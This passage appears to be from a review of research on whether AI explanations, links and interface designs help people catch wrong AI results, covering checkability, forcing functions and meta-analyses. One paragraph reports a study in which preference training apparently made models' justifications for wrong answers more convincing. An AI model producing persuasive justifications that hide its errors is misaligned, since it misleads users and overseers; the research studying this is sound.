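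In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger preregistered experiment with 4,927 people, recruited to match the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. Everyone read the same nine answers, taken from Google's AI search on topics such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. One group saw them with clickable links, and another saw them as AI answers without links. Participants rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness on seven-point scales. The measure of trust was the average of these five ratings, with bias reversed.

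Links raised trust by 0.09 points, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The main analysis gives p < .001, but it treats each person's nine ratings as independent. Li and Aral also repeatedly reshuffled people between the groups to see how large a difference chance would produce, and this gave p = .03, so the effect is probably real.

In three of the answers each person saw, the researchers replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant link. Trust fell by 0.02 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.05 to a rise of 0.01. The bad link evidently didn't reduce trust much. But the other links were still valid, so the experiment doesn't show that people would trust an answer with only bad links as much.

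Google's original answer about fighting inflation included policies for fighting deflation, the opposite problem, and cited an article about deflation. Links still raised trust in it significantly, as they did for only two of the other eight topics. Participants could have noticed this error without opening a link, although those without some knowledge of economics might have missed it.

Both experiments measured attitude. Li and Aral's participants never had to accept or reject an answer, and most of the questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime, had no agreed correct answer. The results are therefore compatible with those of Kim and colleagues, who found that good links made people rate wrong answers higher but accept them less often. Whether bad links make people accept more wrong answers remains to be tested. A test would need to compare wrong answers with good links, bad links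 and no links.

### Why an explanation might make people accept more

People may take an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people rarely work through each explanation, because this takes effort, and instead form a general impression of how good the AI is. If so, the content of the explanation hardly matters. But describing how the system works doesn't seem to be enough to create this impression. In Li and Aral's study, one group first read a description of how Google's AI search checks its answers against "high-quality web results", along with some of its limitations, and their trust did not change detectably.

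People may also accept wrong results because fluent writing seems true. Kim and colleagues argue that people who lack time or knowledge rely on surface qualities, and language models write fluently whether or not they are right. Experiments on tone give this idea little support. Morrison and colleagues worded some explanations assertively ("This is definitely a…") and others tentatively ("This might be a…"), and found no detectable effect on reliance. Marusich and colleagues likewise found that more persuasive wording did not raise reliance further. However, neither experiment tested fluency itself, because a tentative sentence can be as fluent as an assertive one.

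People may also check an answer less when it comes with an explanation, because reading supporting facts may feel like verifying the answer, even though those facts come from the same system. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 65.3% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer without an explanation, compared with 27.6% when it had one. People also opened links slightly less often when there was an explanation, but this difference was only marginally significant (p = .09).

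Si and colleagues' data fit that account less well. People who had both the passages and the explanation spent 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than people with the passages alone (2.5 minutes), so they apparently didn't skip the evidence. Most said they had based their judgment on the evidence. Yet when ChatGPT was wrong, they seemed to do worse than people with the passages alone, though the difference was not significant. If the difference is real, the explanation may have influenced how people read the passages.

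These accounts make different predictions, so an experiment can tell them apart:

| Proposed reason | What researchers could change | What should happen if the reason is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of competence | Replace the content with a placebo | False acceptance stays as high as with the real explanation |
| Fluent writing | Rewrite the same content clumsily | False acceptance falls |
| Reading replaces checking | Make everyone open the evidence before deciding | The explanation no longer raises false acceptance |

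The first two tests can give the same result for different reasons, because a placebo explanation is usually fluent too. It would help to cross them by showing people real or empty content in either fluent or clumsy prose.

Such a study should also be between-participants. When only some answers have explanations, participants may take a missing explanation as a warning. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 28 people wrote that they had gone against the model's answer when it gave no explanation. Part of the apparent effect of explanations may therefore have come from suspicion of unexplained answers, which would not arise with a search engine that never gave explanations.

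People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, so they do pay some attention to content. But the contradictions arose naturally in the answers to three questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. These questions may have differed from the others in ways that also affected acceptance. Planting a contradiction in a random half of the explanations for each question would give a fairer test.

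### Making people decide first

If people accept explanations too quickly, one remedy is to make them think before they see one. Buçinca and colleagues call such designs cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine, where doctors use checklists and pauses to avoid hasty diagnoses.

In the experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and were asked to swap the ingredient with the most carbohydrates for one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its advice and explanation straight away, either alone or with a note of the AI's confidence when that confidence was low. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the advice. A further condition had no AI. Each person used up to two of these designs and answered 12 scored questions with each.

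| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the advice was right (derived) | – | 72% | 67% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance considerably, but people who saw wrong advice still did much worse than people who had no AI. Results did not differ significantly between answering before seeing the advice, waiting for it and asking for it, so we can't tell from this experiment which works best. The designs also did not significantly reduce how often people copied the AI's wrong advice for the complete swap (26% against 30%).

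Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the forcing designs cost people some correct answers when the AI was right. A quarter of the questions had wrong advice, so

$$A_{\text{right advice}} = \frac{A_{\text{all}} - 0.25\,A_{\text{wrong advice}}}{0.75}$$

This gives the last row of the table and a loss of about 5 points. That estimate could easily be off by several points in either direction because it combines rounded, uncertain averages. If the figures are accurate, a gain of 19 points on wrong advice and a loss of 5 on right advice would balance out when about 21% of the advice is wrong. With 10% wrong, forcing would lower overall accuracy by 2 to 3 points.

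Similarly, Berger and colleagues found in 2026 that people usually reject correct advice when they disagree with it, though answering first may not be the cause. A designer who has people answer before seeing the advice should therefore expect some false rejections and measure them as well as the fall in false acceptances.

The added time is easier to predict. A 30-second wait on each of 1,000 results adds more than eight hours of work. Waiting only on results that the system marks as uncertain would take less time, but it wouldn't help with errors the system fails to mark.

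People also found the forcing designs more complex, rating them 2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64 when the advice appeared immediately. Average ratings of trust and liking were slightly lower with forcing, but not significantly so. Participants who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A developer who chose the interface by its ratings could therefore pick the one with which people catch fewer errors.

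Buçinca and colleagues also tested whether the benefit depended on how much people enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the advice was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct swaps from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait. Among people low in it, the share rose from 3% to about 6%, which was not a significant increase. But both groups improved by similar amounts, 21 and 17 points, at choosing the ingredient to remove. The evidence that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking is mixed.

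In an image search, asking the analyst for a provisional judgment before showing the heat map would at least make them compare the two hotel rooms before it draws their attention to the similarities. A fair test would give a second group the same photographs and the same total time, but show them the heat map from the start, so that longer viewing could not explain any benefit.

### Showing people false results

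To measure over-reliance, researchers have to show people wrong results, which they usually present as the output of a working system. Kim and colleagues described their fictional model as a prototype that could answer a wide range of questions, and didn't reveal that half of its answers would be wrong. Afterwards they reminded participants that some of the answers might have been inaccurate. Li and Aral warned people at the start that they might see fictitious information, and explained at the end how they had altered the answers.

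Warning participants in advance that some results will be wrong lets them give better-informed consent, but it may also make them more suspicious than ordinary users, so they may accept wrong results less often than people do in real use. The comparison between conditions remains fair if everyone receives the same warning. The consent form can give this warning without revealing how many results are wrong or which ones.

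A general reminder after the study seems too weak. A participant who accepted three false answers still won't know which ones were false, and *Don't be Fooled* suggests that wrong explanations can affect what people do later. A better debriefing would list every wrong result they saw, with the right answer and any false reason given in the explanation. This matters more in studies of health advice than in studies of bird identification.

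The debriefing should also cover errors that the researchers didn't create. One of the Google answers in Li and Aral's experiment recommended a tetanus booster every ten years for people aged 19 to 26, while the article it cited gave a much wider age range. A debriefing limited to the researchers' own changes would leave that mistake uncorrected.

Planting errors in real work requires stronger safeguards. Dror and Wertheim gave fingerprint examiners altered candidate lists as part of their normal casework, which made their behaviour realistic. But in a live trafficking case, a planted match could send investigators to the wrong hotel. Researchers could use closed cases instead, or have someone outside the experiment remove every planted result before anyone acts on it.

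## Checkability: when an explanation helps people catch errors

Explanations sometimes help people catch wrong results. Highlighted sentences made people less likely to accept wrong results in Qu and colleagues' film study, and links to sources made Kim and colleagues' participants better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both gave people something to compare the result with. Checkability is how easily a person can use an explanation to confirm or refute a result, and some researchers argue that it determines whether an explanation helps at all.

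### The argument that most explanations cannot help

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, proposed checkability as the reason why experiments on explanations seemed to contradict one another. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People gain from a system's advice only if they can tell when it is wrong.
2. Most explanations don't let people check whether the advice is right.
3. So most explanations don't help people make decisions.

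Fok and Weld use "gain" to mean complementary performance, in which a person and a system together do better than either does alone. They compare a useful explanation to what computer scientists call a certificate, which lets a person quickly check an answer that the system may have taken a long time to find. For example, working out whether a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match can take exponentially longer as the network grows, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each link once.

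Even a poor system is useful if people can check its output this easily. Suppose the system is right with probability a and a person working alone is right with probability p. If the explanation lets the person recognise every right output, they accept those and solve the rest themselves, so

$$\text{accuracy together} = a + (1-a)\,p$$

In Fok and Weld's example, a system that is right only 10% of the time raises a person's accuracy from 80% to 82%.

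The claim that people gain only if they can tell when advice is wrong is nearly true by definition if the aim is complementary performance, because someone who accepts everything does exactly as well as the system. The claim is false if the aim is only to do better than a person alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that illustrates both points, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they gained a lot but would have done better by copying it. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, knowing the subject can sometimes help people tell when advice is wrong, which is the role Fok and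 Weld assign to explanations.

For retrieved results, "the system alone" means accepting everything on the list. People do better than that only if they catch more wrong results than they reject right ones:

$$e\,(1-F) > (1-e)(1-H)$$

Complementary performance is hard to achieve when errors are rare. At the rates Irons and colleagues found for people checking facts against three passages, it would require more than about 16% of the answers to be wrong. If 10% were wrong, those people would still catch about four errors in five, but they would be less accurate overall than someone who accepted every answer. An explanation can therefore be worth having where false acceptances are harmful, even if it doesn't produce complementary performance.

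Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier experiments to support the claim that most explanations aren't checkable. Five had both a checkable explanation and complementary performance, and 21 had neither. The other three were unclear, because people did just as well with only the system's output and a confidence score.

The split is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations were checkable and describe no safeguard against being influenced by the results. The tasks also differ. The five successes include mazes and trivia questions, whose answers people can check on the spot. Many of the failures involve predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, that nobody could check at the time even with an explanation. The split therefore also fits a simpler claim, that explanations help on tasks with checkable answers.

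Explanations in the same format can differ in whether they let people check a result. If a system answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted source stating this, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. If a system classifies a film review as positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest, because the reviewer may end by calling the film terrible.

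Many explanations can help people confirm a result or reject it, but not both. If the route drawn through a maze crosses a wall, that route is wrong, but another may exist. When a heat map draws an analyst's attention to a headboard that clearly differs between two hotel rooms, the difference is good evidence against a match. If the headboards look alike, the rooms may still be in different hotels, because hotels buy the same furniture. An explanation of one result also can't establish that the result is the best on the list. Fok and Weld make this point with a maze that has three exits. To check which exit is nearest, a person needs the shortest route to each of the three, not just to the one the system chose.

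Fok and Weld give two reasons why showing how the system reached its output rarely helps. The system can be wrong for a plausible reason, such as similar bed scarves in two different hotels, in which case the explanation doesn't expose the mistake. It can also be right for a bad reason, which may lead a person to reject a correct result. Even someone who avoids that error has to solve the problem from scratch and saves no time. But an explanation that doesn't reflect the system's computation can still be useful if it lets people check the answer.

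Fok and Weld also object to defining appropriate reliance by whether the output turned out to be right. Two identical loan applications may get the same recommendation, and then one borrower repays and the other defaults. They would call reliance appropriate if the person accepts the output when the system is more likely than the person to be right. Chance matters less for retrieved results, because two photographs either show the same hotel or they don't. But a false acceptance can still be sensible if the person is unsure and knows that the system is almost never wrong.

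### What checking costs

Fok and Weld's argument concerns what people can check, but people also have to think that checking is worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat over-reliance as a choice that depends on costs and benefits. In a simplified form of their idea, a person checks a result when

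$$q\,k\,B > C$$

where q is how likely they think it is that the result is wrong, k is the chance that checking would reveal this, B is the benefit of getting the answer right, and C is the cost of checking in time and effort. A checkable explanation raises k or lowers C. Over-trust lowers q, so people who over-trust a system should check less even if checking is easy.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five experiments with 731 people in total. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested an answer that was right about 80% of the time. In some conditions the AI also drew its route through the maze. When its suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who followed the line carefully could see the error.

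In the first experiment, the drawn route clearly reduced over-reliance in hard mazes (50 by 50 squares), but there was no detectable reduction in easy (10 by 10) or medium (25 by 25) mazes. The researchers had predicted no effect in the easy mazes, because people could solve those almost as quickly as they could check the route. The data fit this prediction but don't establish it, because the interval for the easy mazes includes an effect larger than the one found in the hard mazes. The researchers had also predicted a reduction in the medium mazes, but did not detect one.

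The second experiment gave the AI's route in words ("left, up, right" and so on) beside the maze instead of drawing it, which kept the information the same but made it harder to use. People who saw the written route accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the drawn one, and no fewer than people who saw no route. So an explanation that contains the evidence isn't enough if people have to work hard to use it. The comparison between written and drawn routes wasn't fully randomised, because the drawn-route results came from the first experiment.

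Making errors more obvious helped further. In one version, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. The sample is so small, however, that nearly a fifth of users might still occasionally accept one. A system that could detect its own illegal step would normally avoid it, so the blue route is best seen as an ideal explanation rather than something a designer could copy.

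In the fourth experiment, 114 people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions at the higher rate. About a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so checking one raised expected earnings by at most a quarter of a cent at the low rate and about 12 cents at the high rate. Studies that pay a small flat fee may therefore find more over-reliance than would occur among people with a lot to lose.

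In the last experiment, people chose whether to give up some of their pay to see the explanation. They gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for a drawn route than for a written one. That suggests they could recognise the easier explanation, though 19 credits were worth only about 2 cents.

Mazes are a favourable test because the drawn route contains everything needed to judge it. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that highlights on photographs and texts only partly explain a prediction, and they don't know how well their findings apply to such highlights. A heat map makes it easier to find the region that drove the similarity score, but the analyst still has to judge what that region proves.

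### The same kind of explanation on different material

If checkability depends on the reader and the task, the same explanation should help in some settings and fail in others. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) found such a contrast with photographs in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. Participants saw a picture with an image classifier's label and confidence, then accepted or rejected the label. Some also saw one of three kinds of heat map, while others saw the three most similar training images from the class the classifier had named. One set of pictures came from ImageNet, which has a thousand mostly everyday categories, and the other showed 120 breeds of dog.

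| Shown with the label | Accuracy, everyday categories | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and heat map (GradCAM) | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and heat map (Extremal Perturbation) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Confidence and map of whatever stands out | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

These averages include pictures that the researchers subtly altered to fool the classifier. For everyday categories, people were significantly more accurate with similar images than with GradCAM maps or maps of whatever stood out in the picture. The researchers don't report a significant advantage over confidence alone, and the group averages suggest a gain of about 0 to 7 points. For dog breeds, people were significantly less accurate with similar images than with confidence alone.

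Checkability may explain the difference. Most people can see whether a picture shows the same kind of object as three examples. But two breeds of dog may differ only in details that a layperson doesn't know to look for, so the examples may seem to confirm a wrong label. Because the examples always came from the class the classifier had named, they could never show the dog's true breed when the label was wrong. The study didn't test this possibility, which it could have done by comparing dog experts with laypeople.

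The scores are also weaker than they look, because two thirds of the pictures in each pool had wrong labels. A person who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time if their pictures matched the pool, and no group reached that level on the dog pictures.

Fok and Weld count the study by Nguyen and colleagues among those without complementary performance, which isn't quite right. For unaltered everyday pictures, Nguyen and colleagues weighted the results to match how often each type of picture occurs in ImageNet. An automatic rule that accepted any label above a confidence threshold was then right 80.8% of the time, compared with 84.8% for people shown confidence scores and 88.8% for people shown the best heat maps. The higher accuracy with heat maps may reflect a greater readiness to accept labels, which would help here because the classifier is right on about 73% of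 ImageNet pictures. That readiness would not raise accuracy in the full test, where most labels were wrong and heat maps barely changed the average. On pictures of dogs, people did worse than the automatic rule with or without heat maps.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found another contrast, this time with explanations written by language models. In one experiment, 80 people, 20 per condition, each answered ten questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time.

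| Shown with the questions | Accuracy | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and expert-written explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and model-written explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Only the group that saw model-written explanations did better than the AI. These people agreed more often with right answers and also corrected more wrong ones, so the explanations didn't just make them more compliant. The 24-point gain in accuracy over the answer alone is convincing even with groups of 20. The 20-point gain in corrections is less certain because its margin of error is at least 15 points. Cohen and colleagues report a significant difference in corrections between the conditions, but the test statistic is identical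 to the one for accuracy, which suggests a copying mistake.

The other task used Raven's matrices, puzzles in which people work out the missing picture in a pattern. A hundred people tried ten hard puzzles each. They scored 24.6% alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Nothing added to the AI's answer made a significant difference to their scores. People who saw model-written explanations corrected the AI least often, in 16.2% of the cases where it was wrong, compared with 37.5% for people who saw probabilities. The differences in correction rates narrowly missed significance (p = .055).

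A smaller experiment with 27 people measured accuracy and confidence at each stage of a decision. Accuracy on similar puzzles rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when people saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after they then saw an explanation. Confidence hardly changed with the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale with the explanation.

A reader can check each step of a written argument against the wording of an LSAT question. An explanation of a picture puzzle describes shapes in words, which the reader has to match to the picture, much as people had to do with the written maze routes. That would explain the contrast, but the LSAT explanations came from ChatGPT-5 and the puzzle explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, so the quality of the explanations may have mattered more than the task.

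The LSAT result also casts doubt on Vasconcelos and colleagues' suggestion that explanations failed on LSAT questions in a study by Bansal and colleagues because they were too complicated to check. The expert-written explanations that Cohen and colleagues used came from that study, and they helped much less than the new model-written ones. The older explanations may have been hard to check, but explanations of LSAT questions evidently aren't hard to check in general.

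### Evidence one click away

Both accounts predict that people will use evidence if it is easy to reach. In the fact-checking experiment *Show me the evidence*, by Greta Warren and colleagues, the evidence was one click away in the same window. The 208 participants each saw eight claims, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. A language model judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two boxes beside each verdict to see the documents the model had used.

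The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. The first saw an explanation of the verdict that referred to the documents. The second saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, which showed where the claim and documents agreed or conflicted. The third, a control group, saw a sentence restating the verdict and the certainty, so all three groups had some text to read.

| | Restated verdict only | Explanation of verdict | Explanation of uncertainty |
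|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Sensitivity, d′ (derived) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Opened all the documents | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Rated usefulness of the text (1–7) | 4.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 |

The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the verdict (p = .16), and there was no sign that the effect differed between right and wrong verdicts. The margin of error for the difference in how often people used wrong verdicts is about 8 points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate change in either direction. Everyone also judged the same four wrong verdicts, a small sample of the errors a fact-checking system might make.

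When people saw explanations, the share who opened all the documents fell from 83% to about 56%. The explanations quoted or summarised the documents, so people may have learned enough from them to skip reading that wouldn't have changed their decision. Or they may have checked less carefully and been lucky that this didn't lead to mistakes on these claims. A study could separate the two possibilities by comparing explanations that summarise the documents correctly with explanations that leave out a crucial sentence. The figures also count documents that people opened but may not have read.

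Even with explanations, people in Warren and colleagues' study looked at much more evidence than people in Kim and colleagues' experiment, most of whom never clicked on a link. Only three of Warren and colleagues' 208 participants opened no documents. The researchers think that keeping the documents in the same window made checking easier, which fits the idea that people weigh the effort of checking. The task may also have mattered, because participants had to imagine that their job was to release assessments of claims.

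Warren and colleagues suggest that having the evidence at hand stopped the explanations from increasing over-reliance. The experiment can't establish this, because every group had the documents. It would need two more groups that couldn't open any evidence, one with an explanation and one without.

The response options also affect what the percentages mean. People chose between "Use AI prediction" and "Do more research". The researchers had first asked whether each claim was true, but people in trial sessions concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a limit of five minutes per claim. With the new options, someone who thought a verdict was probably right could still choose more research because they wanted a third source before publishing. A follow-up question let people say whether the AI was incorrect or they needed more information,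 but the percentages above combine the two answers. In the control group, about 27% of correct verdicts led to more research, and these shouldn't all be counted as false rejections. The d′ values in the table therefore measure how well people chose which verdicts to use, not how well they knew which were false.

The doctoral thesis of co-author Sun (2026), *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reprints the paper and reports the same experiment, so it isn't a second study.

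### Scoring whether a justification exposes errors

Researchers usually classify explanations as checkable by judgment, which was a weakness of Fok and Weld's table. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a score for what they call error verifiability, meaning how well a justification lets a reader judge whether an answer is correct. A rater first judges the answer alone. The same or another rater then judges it with the justification. This sorts the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the first judgment was correct. The score is the average, over the four groups, of the share of correct judgments made with the justification:

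$$v_{\text{bal}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\big(v_{\text{right, judged correctly}} + v_{\text{right, misjudged}} + v_{\text{wrong, judged correctly}} + v_{\text{wrong, misjudged}}\big)$$

Each group counts equally regardless of size, so a rater who accepts every answer scores only 0.5 even if the model is nearly always right.

The formula can be rearranged to make its meaning clearer. Let R be the share of mistaken first judgments that end up correct with the justification, and S the share of correct first judgments that end up mistaken, each averaged over right and wrong answers. Then

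$$v_{\text{bal}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(R - S)$$

If a justification corrects 40% of mistakes and turns 10% of correct judgments into mistakes, its score is 0.65. A justification that changes no judgments scores 0.5.

The score can be high even when the justification is useless, because people sometimes change their minds for no reason. Suppose two raters judge the same answers independently, each is right 80% of the time, and the justification influences neither. The second rater will correct 80% of the first one's mistakes and reverse 20% of the first one's correct judgments, which gives a score of 0.8. Researchers could allow for this by having raters judge some answers twice without justifications and using that score as the baseline.

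Most of the raters in Zhu and colleagues' study were language models. To test whether the models could substitute for people, Zhu and colleagues had 19 undergraduates judge answers to competition mathematics problems. The students were correct 83.6% of the time with the answer alone and 80.9% with the justification, a difference well within the margin of error. The models and the students agreed moderately (Cohen's kappa was about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The results from the model raters are therefore, at best, suggestive of how people would perform.

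For those raters, justifications from more accurate models did not make errors easier to catch. Across five sets of questions, the most accurate of seven models tended to score among the lowest, mainly because raters missed more of their errors. Training on human preferences had a similar effect. When one small model answered school arithmetic questions, its justifications led raters to catch 72% of the wrong answers they had accepted without them, but only 60% after such training. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the training made justifications for wrong answers more convincing. The seven models did not include any of today's leading ones, but the result is a reason not to assume that better systems give more checkable explanations.

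Adding new information to the justifications raised the score, but rewording them or adding phrases to express the model's confidence didn't. For mathematics, the researchers compared the answer with other solutions from the same model and rewrote the justification to mention any conflicts. For factual questions, they used an external fact-check. As with the blue maze route, the justification exposed errors because something else had already found signs of them. In a search system, a second source that disagrees with the first could provide those signs.

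### What the meta-analyses found

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, on people working with AI. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

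The presence of an explanation did not significantly change either figure, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might give explanations less attention. Their analysis doesn't justify that suggestion, because the experiments with explanations also differed from those without them in their tasks, participants and AI systems. The analysis also grouped all explanations together. If Fok and Weld are right that checkable explanations help and most explanations aren't checkable, the average effect would be close to zero even though some explanations work well.

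In a later analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read the studies, and combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. This time, however, the gain over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = .002).

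This doesn't establish that explanations help people catch errors. Bansal and colleagues noted of earlier studies that people can improve just by agreeing with a good AI more often. The paper reports no similar advantage over whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, and only 171 results allowed that comparison. It also calls the finding exploratory and does not correct for the number of features tested. Many of the experiments involved writing or other creative work, where nobody accepts or rejects a result.

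The agents may have made mistakes too. A second agent rechecked 30 of the decisions about which papers to include and agreed with 83% of them, though it couldn't get the full text for the rest. The agents already record the type of task and how people and AI share the work. If they also recorded whether each explanation let people check the answer, the analysis could test Fok and Weld's claim on far more than 29 results, as long as the agent classifying the explanations couldn't see the experiments' results.
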